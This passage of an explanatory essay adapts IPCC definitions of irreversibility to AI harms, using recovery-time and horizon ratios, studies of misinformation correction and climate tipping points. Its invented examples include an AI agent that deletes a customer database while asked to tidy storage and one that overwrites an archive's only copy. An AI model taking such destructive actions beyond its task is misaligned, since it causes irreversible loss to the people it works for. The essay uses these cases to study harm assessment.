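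This test is close to the one in AR6, with *R* as the time needed for restoration and *H* as the governance-relevant horizon, but it differs in three ways. It requires only functional equivalence, it counts deliberate repair, whereas the IPCC counts only natural processes, and it lets *R* exceed *H* by any amount, whereas AR6 requires a large margin.

A harm crosses the threshold if it meets three conditions:

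- **Non-restorability:** intervention cannot return the affected system to functional equivalence with its state before the harm.
- **Relational depth:** the harm changes trust, credibility or the standing of institutions across many decisions and settings.
- **Distributional diffusion:** the harm spreads through networks faster than a central authority can contain or correct it.

Duseja applies the idea to false beliefs spread by synthetic misinformation, reputations destroyed by AI-generated defamation, and the loss of jobs to automation on a large scale. The proposed response depends on the type of harm:

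| Type of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| A faulty product, restorable | Ordinary remedies |
| A faulty product, irreversible but local | Strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault |
| A faulty product, irreversible and systemic | Precautions built into the technology |
| Job losses from AI that works as intended | Economic policy to help workers and regions adjust |

The precautions include records of where content came from and deliberate "friction" in user interfaces to slow people down.

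The hospital case fits this scheme well. The patient's injury is irreversible but local, so it falls under strict liability. Other cases fit less well. Suppose an AI system mismanages a dam and wipes out a species of fish along a whole river. The loss is irreversible, but it doesn't alter trust or spread through a network, so it fails two of the three conditions and would count as "local". The threshold therefore cannot serve as a general test of irreversibility, though this is not exactly a mistake, since Duseja designed the scheme for three kinds of harm.

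The scheme assigns job losses to economic policy because the AI worked as intended, so recovery time doesn't affect the response, whether the losses last two years or fifty. Duseja's comparison with the state before the harm would also attribute all 400 lost jobs in the invented town to AI, when AI caused 250 of them.

The proposal is a preprint, which the author posted without waiting for journal review. Its summary gives no length for a "governance-relevant" horizon, so users have to choose their own, as they do with the AR6 test.

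### Whether corrections restore beliefs

Duseja's cases of misinformation and defamation depend heavily on the factual claim that corrected falsehoods continue to influence people. Research on this claim is too divided to give the proposal the support it needs.

In the standard experiment, participants read an invented report that a warehouse caught fire because of carelessly stored flammable materials, and then read a retraction of that claim. When asked later why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the materials. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of evidence that retractions reduce the influence of such claims but rarely eliminate it. The paper adds that offering another cause, such as arson, can eliminate it.

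Claims about a person are closer to defamation, and the effect is less reliable for them. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a fictitious man called John. Some participants read a damaging claim, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and then its retraction. A control group read a harmless statement in its place. The control group's responses showed what people think of John if they have never heard the claim, a baseline that real cases rarely offer. The retracted claim still harmed his image in one experiment. In the other two, participants discounted it completely, so recovery took minutes. But John was a stranger, and some earlier studies did find lasting harm when the claim fitted what people already believed, for instance that a politician from the opposing party had taken money from a criminal.

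AI-generated video may be harder to discount. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake (a realistic fake video) of an official confessing to a bribe, then asked them to rate his guilt from −3 to +3. In one experiment, people who saw it without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those first told it was fake averaged 0.62. A control group, who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, averaged −0.29. About 37% of the video's effect therefore remained despite the warning.

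That is strong evidence against relying on labels alone, but it is not evidence about recovery, because the warning came before the video and so did not correct a belief that people already held. Clark and Lewandowsky also accept that how the task was framed may explain part of the result, since participants had to judge a fictional man from a fictional fake.

Two further studies of political deepfakes differ on whether correction undoes the harm. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave some people false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change after the researchers had explained the deception. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in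 which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians. Both results could be right, because a researcher explaining the deception in person is probably more persuasive than an online fact-check.

Reviews that pool many experiments have not settled the matter either. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their earlier finding that attempts to correct false claims about science are, on average, unsuccessful. They were replying to Butler and others, who hold that corrections do work.

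An assessor cannot get an *R* for a false belief from these studies. Many of the measurements come from a single sitting, and participants usually saw one claim and one correction, whereas Duseja is concerned with large numbers of false claims spreading across whole populations. The assessor can record recovery after a single correction as "often incomplete", but would have to record the recovery time of a society's beliefs as "unknown".

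### Errors and how they show

Most mistakes at this step are visible in the written assessment, without any new data.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Classifying an event instead of a state | The assessment names a launch or an attack, but no quantity that could return to its old level |
| Switching variables | The damage is in jobs and the recovery is in company revenue |
| Checking only the operator's side | "Service restored" appears, but none of the people affected do |
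| Leaving the tolerance open | Two readers accept the same data and disagree about whether the system is back |
| Choosing the baseline to suit the verdict | Nobody explains the baseline year, and moving it by a year or two reverses the result |
| Starting the clock too early | The assessment gives a recovery time although the AI system is still causing the change |

Assessors can also make an error by borrowing a result without checking its baseline. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, measured people's belief in false headlines before a correction, straight after it, and again a week or a month later. Belief rose again over time but stayed lower than before the correction. Researchers in this field say that such beliefs regress "towards baseline", meaning towards how strongly people believed the falsehood before it was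 corrected. For an assessor of misinformation, however, the baseline is what people believed before they encountered the falsehood. An assessor who copied "beliefs returned towards baseline within a month" would therefore record renewed belief in the falsehood as recovery from it.

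## Choosing the timescale

Once an assessor has settled what changed and what would count as recovery, they need a timescale to compare with the recovery time, *R*. The AR5 test uses the time to cause, *C*, and the AR6 test uses the horizon, *H*. The choice seldom matters much in climate science, but for AI it often determines whether a change counts as irreversible, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy its storage, and the agent deletes the customer database in 10 seconds. Technicians restore it from a backup in 2 days. Whether their work counts as recovery is a separate choice, but assume that it does. Two days is 172,800 seconds, so *R*/*C* is 17,280 and the loss is irreversible by the AR5 test. If the company looks a year ahead, *R*/*H* is about 0.005 and the loss is reversible by the AR6 test. Most people would surely agree with the AR6 result, since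 the company has its data back.

Suppose a country's hospitals hand X-ray reading over to AI. Over 30 years, the radiologists retire and the medical schools stop training new ones. Rebuilding the profession would take another 30 years, because the few remaining experts can teach only small classes. *R*/*C* is 1, so the loss is not irreversible by the AR5 test. But if the health ministry needs to be able to manage without the AI within 10 years, *R*/*H* is 3, and the loss may well be irreversible by the AR6 test, depending on what counts as "substantially longer".

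Under the AR5 test, a two-day database outage is therefore more irreversible than the loss of a profession. This result looks even odder beside the climate figures, since the warming that Solomon and colleagues modelled would have an *R*/*C* of only about 330 even if it lasted 100,000 years.

Under the AR5 definition, whether a loss is irreversible also depends on how fast the damage happens, as with the melting of Greenland's ice. If the agent had taken two days to delete the same files, *R*/*C* would be 1 and the loss would not count as irreversible.

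It also isn't always clear when *C* begins, so for AI the AR5 test depends more on the observer than it seems to. The agent needed 10 seconds to delete the files, but someone may have given it the wrong permissions three months earlier. If *C* starts at that mistake, *R*/*C* is about 0.02. Ten seconds is the more natural reading of "time to cause", but a company that wanted to avoid the label "irreversible" could argue for the three months.

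### Why climate scientists rarely had this problem

Damage to the climate system is usually slow. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long parts of the climate would take to change once warming had pushed them past a *tipping point*, the threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. Arctic winter sea ice is one of the quicker cases, at about 20 years (range 10 to 100). The Greenland ice sheet would take about 10,000 years (range 1,000 to 15,000). Even "abrupt" climate change can take a few decades, as MetLink's educational page *Tipping Points* defines it.

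If damage takes decades, a recovery many times slower takes centuries, which is also far longer than most governments plan ahead. The two tests therefore usually agree, and writers on climate can switch between them without causing trouble. Global Tipping Points uses both on a single page. It compares the regrowth of Greenland's ice with the time over which the ice is being lost, as in AR5. It also says many tipping points can't be reversed on timescales that matter to today's decision makers, which is closer to AR6.

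Slow recovery and slow damage tend to go together for a physical reason, which *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* explains for systems driven by a repeating cycle, such as the seasons. A system keeps up with a cycle that is much longer than its response time. If the cycle is much shorter, the system stays more or less where it is, which is why one hot summer doesn't melt an ice sheet.

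A wood flattened by a storm is an exception, and AI adds many more, because a computer can delete in seconds data that people spent decades collecting. *C* differs by a factor of about 95 million between the wiped database and the lost radiologists.

Treating AR5's closing remark about centuries and millennia as a filter would remove the absurd result for the database. But it would also exclude the loss of the radiologists and most other changes that are undone within a lifetime.

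### What the AR5 ratio is still good for

The best reason to keep the AR5 comparison is that a high *R*/*C* is a sign that damage can happen faster than it can be repaired. The figure of 17,280 means that an agent could carry out that many such deletions, one after another, while the technicians were still repairing the first. Nobody can stop a 10-second deletion halfway through, so the company has to limit the agent's permissions and make its backups beforehand. The health ministry, by contrast, has 30 years to notice that the radiologists are disappearing and reopen the courses.

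Research on environmental policy gives some support to comparing damage with repair. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* describes a model in which a system has a probability of collapsing and a probability of recovering in each time step. How the paper classifies policies depends on both probabilities. The researchers applied the model to the climate, fisheries and farming, and roughly estimated the probabilities from how long each system typically stays in each state.

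The probability of collapse depends on how often damage happens, while *C* is how long the damage takes. If the agent wipes the database on average a year after each restoration, the company is without its data about 0.5% of the time. If the average is a day, the figure is about 67%. *R*/*C* is 17,280 in both cases. The ratio shows how bad things could get if the agent repeated its mistake as fast as it could, not how bad they are likely to get.

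So *R*/*C* is worth reporting as a warning about speed, but the assessor should judge irreversibility by *R*/*H*, which requires choosing *H*.

### The political and ethical horizons

Climate research offers two ready-made time horizons. Buhr and colleagues found both in two of the most influential papers on climate tipping points, a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Timothy Lenton and others introduced the two horizons in a 2008 paper, where they drew up the first shortlist of parts of the climate that could tip and set the ethical horizon at about 1,000 years. Armstrong McKay and colleagues used 10,000 years in their reassessment.

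In the supplement to the 2022 paper, Armstrong McKay and Lenton (2022) use the political and ethical horizons to set conditions for listing a change as one that policymakers should care about. Human activity must be able to trigger the tipping point within the political horizon, and the resulting change must become visible within the ethical one. Neither paper uses these horizons to measure recovery. A change could meet both conditions and still be reversible, which the researchers allow as a special case.

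Armstrong McKay and colleagues lengthened the ethical horizon to better account for slow changes in ice sheets. Greenland's ice is expected to take about 10,000 years to collapse, so a strict limit of 1,000 years would exclude it unless the collapse was unusually fast. They add that such slow changes also matter sooner, for instance by speeding up sea level rise.

Using these figures as *H* in the AR6 test gives them a new purpose and reverses the effect of a longer horizon. A longer horizon lets more changes onto a list of tipping points, but fewer changes count as irreversible in the AR6 test, because *R* has to exceed *H*.

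Suppose a dictator uses AI surveillance to stay in power, and the regime would last 300 years before people could restore free elections. With a horizon of 50 years, *R*/*H* is 6. With the ethical horizons of 1,000 and 10,000 years, it is 0.3 and 0.03, so the regime would count as reversible on either, although about twelve generations would have lived under it. "Ethical" is a misleading name for a horizon used this way. Buhr and colleagues similarly warn that calling the loss of ice reversible on geological timescales, when species die out in the meantime, implicitly treats those species as dispensable.

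O'Riordan, writing about democracy and sustainability, proposes 100 years as the political window and a millennium as the ethical horizon, because changes such as the melting of Greenland's ice may take well over 1,000 years to reverse. This is a good reason to care about the next thousand years, but it doesn't work as a way to choose *H*. If the assessor takes *H* from the recovery time, *R*/*H* is always close to 1 and hardly anything can count as irreversible.

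### Choosing a horizon for AI

Something other than *R* has to justify the choice of horizon, and the most natural basis is how long the people affected can wait. Buhr and colleagues note that researchers may think in centuries while managers think in years and decades, and that choosing a timescale involves deciding whose interests count. The company that runs an AI system and the people the system harms may have very different horizons, and the horizon of the people harmed should normally come first.

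For the failure of a service, the obvious timescale is **the time an institution can bear the loss**. A clinic might manage on paper for 8 hours. If it lost its records and needed two days to restore them, *R*/*H* would be 6, although the same outage would be trivial for a company looking a year ahead. This horizon is useful because there is often evidence for it, such as cash reserves, fallback procedures and earlier outages. But an institution may be able to bear a loss that its customers can't. For example, a bank can survive a month of wrongly frozen accounts more easily than a customer whose rent is due.

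**A term of office** suits a different purpose, deciding who should have to approve an AI system. If recovery takes much longer than the term, the officials who approved the system will have left before anyone knows whether the damage can be undone. A term of office is a poor measure of harm, though, because its length has nothing to do with how much people suffer. The same 12-year loss has an *R*/*H* of 2.4 for a government with a five-year term and 6 for a member of the US House of Representatives, with a two-year term.

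For jobs and skills, **a working life** of about 40 years is a more relevant timescale. The 30 years needed to rebuild radiology would be three quarters of a working life, so someone starting out today might see the profession return before retiring, but a 55-year-old radiologist with perhaps 10 years left to work would not. The assessor should therefore use the working years the affected workers have left, and may need to report younger and older workers separately.

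**A generation**, say 25 or 30 years, suits things that people learn from one another, such as a craft or a minority language. If children grow up without it, the people who could have taught them may be gone by the time anyone tries to bring it back. Recovery then has to start from books and recordings, if there are any.

The strongest candidate for *H* is **the time before further harm builds on the first**, if an assessor can estimate it. Suppose an AI system puts a false dose into a drug reference that other publishers copy every three months. Until the next copying date, one editor can correct the error in a week, but after that it will be in dozens of other works and may take years to remove. *H* is three months, and *R*/*H* is about 0.08 if the editor starts in time. Greenland has a similar deadline because cooling has to come before the ice sheet shrinks past its critical volume.

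This horizon depends on how the system works, not on anyone's patience, so two assessors with the same facts should reach the same figure. Missing the deadline also makes *R* longer, whereas missing an election does not. But assessors often won't know the deadline in advance, and some harms don't build on each other. In either case, assessors will have to fall back on how long people can wait.

### The objection that the verdict is arbitrary

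An assessor who can choose *H* freely can call any loss with a finite recovery time either reversible or irreversible. For a loss that lasts 20 years, *R*/*H* is 10 with a horizon of 2 years and 0.1 with a horizon of 200 years. "Irreversible" then seems to describe the assessor's preference rather than the loss itself. A critic could cite the tenfold extension of the ethical horizon as a real case, since the researchers changed the limit to suit ice sheets they already considered important. They did, however, state the change and the reason for it.

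Climate policy has faced a very similar problem since 1990. Governments compare greenhouse gases by their *global warming potential*, the warming effect of a tonne of gas over a set period relative to that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so its global warming potential falls as the period gets longer. The IPCC's second assessment put it at 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500 years (UNFCCC, 2014). A country deciding whether to cut methane or carbon dioxide first could reach different answers depending on which period it used.

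According to the same slides, the IPCC offered the three periods in 1990 only as candidates for discussion. Policymakers mostly settled on 100 years. In *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, Sarofim and Giordano (2018) suggest that this may be partly because it was the middle value. They quote AR5's statement that there is "no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices". *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's AR5, similarly states that no single threshold for dangerous warming can be set without value judgements.

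Stating the time horizon makes disagreements about it visible. If two assessors agree that a loss will last 20 years, but one uses a 5-year horizon and the other a 50-year horizon, only the first will call the loss irreversible. With both horizons stated, they can see that another study of the recovery time won't settle their dispute.

Unstated time horizons cause confusion even where nearly everyone uses the same one. The GHG Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* explains that the 100-year horizon is so standard for warming potentials that writers rarely mention it. Some writers now quote methane's 20-year figure because it is much higher. A reader who sees that figure without its horizon can't tell whether methane has become more harmful or the writer has changed the horizon.

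People can also examine a horizon by working out the *discount rate* it implies, which is the yearly rate at which someone marks down future harm. Sarofim and Giordano calculated the rate that would weight methane against carbon dioxide in the same way as each horizon. The 100-year horizon matches a rate of 3.3% and the 20-year horizon 12.6%. At 3.3%, damage of $100 in 20 years' time counts as about $52 today, but at 12.6% it counts as about $9, which is much harder to defend to someone who is now a child. These rates apply to greenhouse gases and don't carry over to AI, but people can ask an assessor of AI the same kind of question, such as why these people should have to wait 50 years, or why 5 is already too long.

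The objection is also weaker for very short and very long recoveries. On nearly any defensible horizon, a two-hour outage is reversible and a 5,000-year loss is irreversible, and the classification of a categorical loss doesn't depend on *H*. The objection is strongest for recoveries that take from a few months to a century or so. Many changes to jobs, skills and institutions probably fall in this range, so the objection does matter for AI.

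Stating the horizon doesn't settle who should choose it. If a legal duty depends on the word "irreversible", a company that chooses its own horizon can in effect decide what the law requires of it. Buhr and colleagues argue that the horizon should be open to democratic deliberation. That makes sense for a law, but it would be excessive for a company's internal report on a lost database, which only needs to state the horizon and justify it in a sentence.

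### Reporting several horizons

An assessor can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the recovery time itself and judging whether the change is irreversible over each of several horizons. AR5 offers a partial precedent in a table of climate changes that might be abrupt or irreversible. According to the table's caption, quoted in Curry's 2013 blog post *Did the AR5 take the dangerous out of AGW*, one column gives typical recovery times along with the verdict on irreversibility. Sarofim and Giordano also cite a proposal to publish methane's 20-year and 100-year figures side by side.

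The table applies the rule to three of the invented cases, with *R*/*H* in brackets.

| Change | Recovery time | Irreversible | Borderline | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped database | 2 days | For a clinic that can manage on paper for 8 hours (6) | For a shop that can trade for a day without it (2) | For a company looking a year ahead (0.005) |
| Loss of radiologists | 30 years | For a government with a five-year term (6) | For a ministry that needs them back within 10 years (3) | Over a century (0.3) |
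| AI-assisted dictatorship | 300 years | For a citizen with 50 years to live (6) | Over a century (3) | Over 1,000 years (0.3) |

The horizons differ from row to row because each should matter to someone involved. A 1,000-year horizon, for example, is not useful for a database. An assessor should normally include the horizon that matters to the people worst affected, any horizon that a law or contract specifies, and a longer one to show whether the loss would persist beyond the others. It is best to write these down before estimating *R*, because assessors may be tempted to drop a horizon that gives an inconvenient result.

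Readers with a different horizon can divide *R* by it to reach their own verdict. If there is room for only one verdict, as in a headline or a box on a form, it should include the horizon, for example "irreversible over ten years".

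## Deciding whose efforts count towards recovery

To decide whether a loss is irreversible, we compare its recovery time with a horizon, and the recovery time depends on whose efforts count. A wiped database is back in 2 days if technicians restore it from a backup, but never comes back if nobody does anything. The IPCC counts only natural processes, so by its definition the loss of the database would be irreversible on every horizon. No company with a good backup would accept that, so of the four choices, this is the one where a definition made for the climate fits AI worst.

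### Why the IPCC leaves out deliberate repair

The IPCC's glossaries give no reason for counting only natural processes, but the restriction makes sense for the climate. Researchers can estimate how fast seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, whereas how fast people will remove it depends on taxes, inventions and elections. A government deciding whether to allow more emissions also needs to know how long the consequences will last if nobody cleans up afterwards. Natural recovery time measures this, and promising a clean-up does not shorten it.

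Other environmental researchers do count human effort. Buhr and colleagues quote a 2010 definition by Yaron and others, under which a change underground is irreversible only if it resists both natural fading and attempts to clean it up. They also quote the philosopher Holmes Rolston's "reversibility maxim", which counts restoration by people. Under it, people should not disturb an ecosystem in such a way that "we cannot, if we later wish, put it back as it was".

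### What carbon dioxide removal changes

With natural processes alone, the warming from carbon dioxide lasts more than a thousand years. People could shorten that by taking the gas out of the air, for instance by planting forests or building machines that filter it out.

*The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model* describes a simulation that raised carbon dioxide until the Arctic Ocean was ice-free all year, then lowered it until the original ice cover returned. The simulation showed no evidence of irreversibility.

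Many other parts of the climate lag behind carbon dioxide. In *Reversibility in an Earth System model in response to CO2 concentration changes*, Boucher and colleagues (2012) gradually raised carbon dioxide to four times its pre-industrial level and lowered it again from several points along the way. Some quantities followed carbon dioxide almost immediately, but most trailed even the global temperature. Low clouds and the layering of the Southern Ocean took longer to recover than the researchers expected. Zickfeld (2013) summarised a comparison of simpler climate models run by fifteen groups. In these models, returning carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels within 100 to 1,000 years required large amounts of artificial removal, and temperature and sea level still recovered much later than carbon dioxide.

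In a 2022 study that Buhr and colleagues quote, Kim and others mapped this lag across the globe. They raised carbon dioxide in a climate model from 367 to 1,468 ppm, at 1% a year for 140 years, then lowered it at the same rate for another 140. They averaged 28 runs that began from different starting conditions, so that natural variations would largely cancel out.

For any place on the map, temperature plotted against carbon dioxide gives one line for the way up and another for the way down. If the place cools exactly as it warmed, the lines coincide. If it cools late, they enclose a loop. Let *x*<sub>up</sub>(*F*) and *x*<sub>down</sub>(*F*) be the temperatures at concentration *F* on the way up and on the way down. The area of the loop is then

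*A* = ∫ |*x*<sub>down</sub>(*F*) − *x*<sub>up</sub>(*F*)| d*F*

taken over the whole range from 367 to 1,468 ppm. A large *A* means strong hysteresis. Kim and others classed a place as reversible if the two lines met again somewhere between 1,300 ppm and the starting level, and as irreversible if the loop stayed open. By this measure, the change in temperature was irreversible over 89% of the Earth's surface and the change in rain and snow over 58%. The places on land where both changes were irreversible and hysteresis was strong were mostly in developing countries.

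The figure of 89% is less alarming than it looks. Most of the delay in temperature comes from inertia, which a simple equation describes:

d*x*/d*t* = λ(*x*<sub>eq</sub> − *x*)

Here *x*<sub>eq</sub> is the temperature a place would eventually reach if carbon dioxide stayed at its current level, and λ is how fast the place approaches that temperature. If λ were 0.02 per year, for example, a place would close 63% of the gap to *x*<sub>eq</sub> in 50 years. This equation alone explains 84% of the variation in loop area between places for temperature, but only 39% for rain and snow.

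An open loop therefore shows only that a place has not recovered by the time carbon dioxide returns to its earlier level. Kim and others acknowledge that the place may recover later, and they call their definition "soft". In terms of the AR6 test, they set *H* close to zero and measured it from when the gas returned to its earlier level. Someone who could wait another century might reach the opposite conclusion from the same simulation.

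The simulation also assumes an enormous repair effort. One ppm of carbon dioxide weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the air in the model loses roughly 8,600 billion tonnes in 140 years, or about 61 billion tonnes a year on average. The ocean would absorb some of this at first and release some later, but people would have to remove most of it.

### How much removal anyone can count on

People can realistically expect to remove far less carbon dioxide, and even that amount is doubtful. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) examined a plan in which the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air in 2060 and warming peaks at about 1.5 °C. They ran it 2,237 times in a simple climate model, with different plausible settings each time. The median run required no extra removal to keep warming at 1.5 °C in 2100. But about a quarter of the runs required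 removing at least 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by then, or about 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060.

Methods other than planting trees currently remove about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Schleussner and colleagues report that these methods would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050. They list possible obstacles, including unproven technology, a lack of business models, weak government support and public opposition. Removal on a very large scale could also do unacceptable harm to the environment or to poorer people, and some of the stored carbon might escape.

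Even if removal works, the world afterwards is different. For every century that warming stays above 1.5 °C, Schleussner and colleagues estimate about 40 centimetres of extra sea-level rise by 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres without overshoot. They consider it misleading to describe overshoot as another way of reaching a similar climate. The cooling would also come too late for most planning. People would need to plan at least 50 years ahead for it to affect decisions such as the height of a sea wall, and the European Union's adaptation strategy covers only three decades.

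Allowing assisted recovery changes *R* for the climate, but nobody can say by how much without also saying how much carbon removal there will be, when it will start and who will pay for it.

### Irreversible does not mean unavoidable

People's efforts count before the damage as well as after it. If carbon dioxide stayed at its present concentration, the planet would go on warming for a long time. Some people took this "warming in the pipeline" to mean that more warming was inevitable whatever happened to emissions. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) corrected this common misreading.

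The concentration of carbon dioxide can stay constant only if people keep adding more, so it is a mistake to confuse a constant concentration with an end to emissions. If people stop emitting, the temperature stays roughly level. Past warming is irreversible, but any further warming depends on future emissions.

The same confusion can easily arise with AI. Suppose 40 towns have lost their local newspaper to websites full of machine-written articles, and no paper is likely to return within a generation. The loss may well be irreversible for those towns, but an assessor should apply that verdict only to them and not treat it as a reason to give up on the 400 towns that still have a paper.

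### Physical and practical irreversibility

When human effort counts, a state can be irreversible in two ways. It is *physically irreversible* if no process available in the actual world would restore the baseline, as when the only copy of a manuscript is burnt. It is *practically irreversible* if restoration is possible in principle, but not within the time, cost or effort that those concerned can bear, as when a manuscript is shredded into a million pieces and its owner can't pay people to sort them.

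Climate researchers do not distinguish kinds of irreversibility consistently. Boucher and colleagues call a system irreversible if it cannot return to its initial state, or if it returns only on a timescale far longer than people normally find practical. Timothy Lenton, in a 2014 definition that Buhr and colleagues also quote, calls a change irreversible if it shows hysteresis, meaning that it persists when the forcing drops back below the tipping point and recovery takes a larger change in forcing. The loss of Greenland's ice is irreversible by Lenton's definition even though a colder climate would restore it. Lenton adds that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice. In 2021, Rosier and others used the phrase "permanently irreversible" to separate one kind of irreversible change from another.

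Lawyers tend to talk about repair. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can be done to restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough. Human efforts therefore count towards recovery, and deciding what is "enough" requires a judgement about what the victim is owed.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, a study of writing on sustainable development and precaution, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, Manson asks what kinds of thing can be irreversible and whether calling something irreversible in that sense only describes it or also partly evaluates it.

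These fields also differ over whose efforts count. Planck counted any process available in the actual world. A doctor who calls an injury irreversible usually means that no existing treatment will restore the lost function, even if a future one might. An economist may call building a factory irreversible because the owner couldn't get the money back by selling it, even though a demolition crew could clear the site in a month. Someone who says a hospital's switch to AI is irreversible could mean that the skills are gone, or only that the contract was expensive. An assessor should find out which is meant before estimating anything.

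### What stands in the way of recovery

It helps to record what is preventing recovery. The table gives an example of each kind of obstacle. The Amazon example comes from Global Tipping Points, the carbon removal examples from Schleussner and colleagues, and the AI examples are illustrations.

| Obstacle | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | If the Amazon rainforest turned into savannah, returning to today's temperature would not bring the forest back for centuries | An AI agent overwrites the only copy of an archive |
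| Technical | Methods of carbon removal other than planting trees are still tiny | Nobody knows how to find and delete every private copy of a model |
| Economic | Too few businesses can make money by removing carbon | A company could retrain a model without the stolen medical records it learned from, but can't afford to |
| Political | Public opposition could prevent removal on a large scale | A government could bring back human caseworkers for benefit claims, but its voters prefer the savings |

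More money can overcome an economic obstacle, but it won't recover the archive. Obstacles can also change from one kind to another. If someone invents a cheap way to remove a few records from a trained model, the company no longer has an economic obstacle. A verdict based on technical or economic obstacles should be dated, because it may be wrong five years later.

Political obstacles can delay a repair, but they may also protect it once people have built it into laws and budgets. *Irreversibility in climate action*, by Le Quéré, Wilson and colleagues, describes how political interests and slow-moving institutions undermine climate action, but it also points to safeguards that keep governments from undoing progress.

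Recovery often faces several obstacles, and the delays add up. In the earlier example, summer sea ice returned 20 years after the temperature began to fall. If governments need 30 years to agree on carbon removal and another 40 to remove enough carbon to start the cooling, *R* is 90 years. With a 100-year horizon, *R*/*H* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the ice returns only 10 years before the horizon ends.

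Economic and political obstacles raise a further problem because people decide whether they remain. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who say reversibility depends on factors such as cost and public support, and others for whom "irreversible" can mean "too costly to reverse". The people who find reversal too costly may not be the people who bear the loss. If a ministry could reopen its radiology courses but chooses not to, it is more accurate to write "the ministry will not pay for it" than "the loss is irreversible", and the public then knows whom to complain to.

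### Why "natural processes" fails for AI

Some recovery happens without human effort. A wood grows back after a storm, and CFC-11 breaks down in the upper atmosphere. Deleted files do not return by themselves, and schools, courts and newspapers recover only through people's efforts. Copied software does not decay, so private copies of a model's released weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could go on working indefinitely.

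Read literally, the IPCC's definition makes nearly every AI-caused state irreversible. A company's loss of its customer data would count as irreversible whether or not the company had a backup. The definition is therefore useless for distinguishing reversible states from irreversible ones, which is its main purpose.

A few AI-caused changes fit the idea of natural recovery because they disappear without anyone trying to repair them. People may forget a false rumour about a local shop. If trading programs drive a share price down within minutes, other traders may buy because the shares are cheap, and the price recovers even though nobody was trying to rescue the market.

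But this idea is hard to apply to slower social changes. Suppose the shortage of radiologists pushes up their pay, so more students apply and medical schools add places. Most of the students want a good job, a few want to save the profession, and the schools want the fees. An assessor can't say how much of the recovery is deliberate repair without knowing everyone's motives.

### Three ways to change the definition

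The simplest change is to delete the word "natural", so that *R* is the time recovery would take by any means. The database then recovers in 2 days, while the data without a copy never recover, and a company needs to be able to tell these cases apart. Duseja's proposal already counts deliberate repair. The change also fits how doctors use the word "irreversible", and it spares the assessor from sorting people's actions into natural and deliberate ones.

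However, "by any means" sets no limit on effort. A rich country could hire radiologists from abroad at five times the usual salary and fill every post within two years. It almost certainly won't, and if it did, other countries would lose theirs. Without the word "natural", an assessor can make most losses look reversible by imagining a big enough effort. The definition also leaves out how much the repair would cost and who would have to do it.

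Another option is to **count ordinary institutional repair but not exceptional effort**. Ordinary repair is what an institution already does with its usual staff, budget and rules, such as restoring backups, correcting published errors, hearing appeals and training replacements. Exceptional effort includes emergency programmes and new inventions. This option is probably the closest to what the IPCC intended, because hearing appeals is part of how a court normally works, just as ocean mixing is part of how the climate normally works. An assessor can often estimate the speed of ordinary repair from records, such as how long a court took over its last thousand appeals.

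The limit of "ordinary" repair is much harder to set. Restoring a backup is routine for a bank, but a village school might need outside help, so the same deletion could be reversible for one and irreversible for the other. A single national average would hide this real difference. More seriously, an AI-caused change can damage the means of repair. If an AI-assisted dictatorship controls the courts and the elections, the assessor can't count them as ordinary repair just because they worked well ten years earlier. Counting only ordinary repair may also make *R* too long, since governments sometimes spend exceptional sums after a disaster.

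The most informative change is to **state recovery time as a function of effort**. Let *e* be the amount of repair work that people do each year, *W* the total amount needed and *L* the delay that no amount of effort can shorten. In the simplest case,

*R*(*e*) = *L* + *W*/*e*

Suppose the country that lost its radiologists needs 1,800 of them, and each takes 12 years to train. The remaining experts can take on 100 students a year. *L* is 12 years and *W*/*e* is 18, so *R* is 30 years. *R* drops to 21 years with 200 students a year and to 15 with 600, but it can't fall below the 12 years that training takes. The ministry needs radiologists within 10 years, so training alone will not be enough, however much it spends, and the ministry could not have learned this from the 30-year total alone.

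The carbon figures from Schleussner and colleagues show how much human effort can shorten recovery. At 10 billion tonnes a year, people could remove 400 billion tonnes in 40 years. At the present 2 million tonnes a year, they would need 200,000 years, and natural processes would remove nearly all of it first.

An economic analysis, *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013), reaches a similar position. It defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does, and treats it as a matter of degree, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it would cost to undo them and whether something else could replace what was lost. Once people have settled what counts as an adequate substitute, they can measure how revocable an action is by the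 cost of undoing it, which changes with time. In the radiologists' case, if the ministry waits until the last experts have retired, it must first find teachers abroad, which raises both *L* and the cost.

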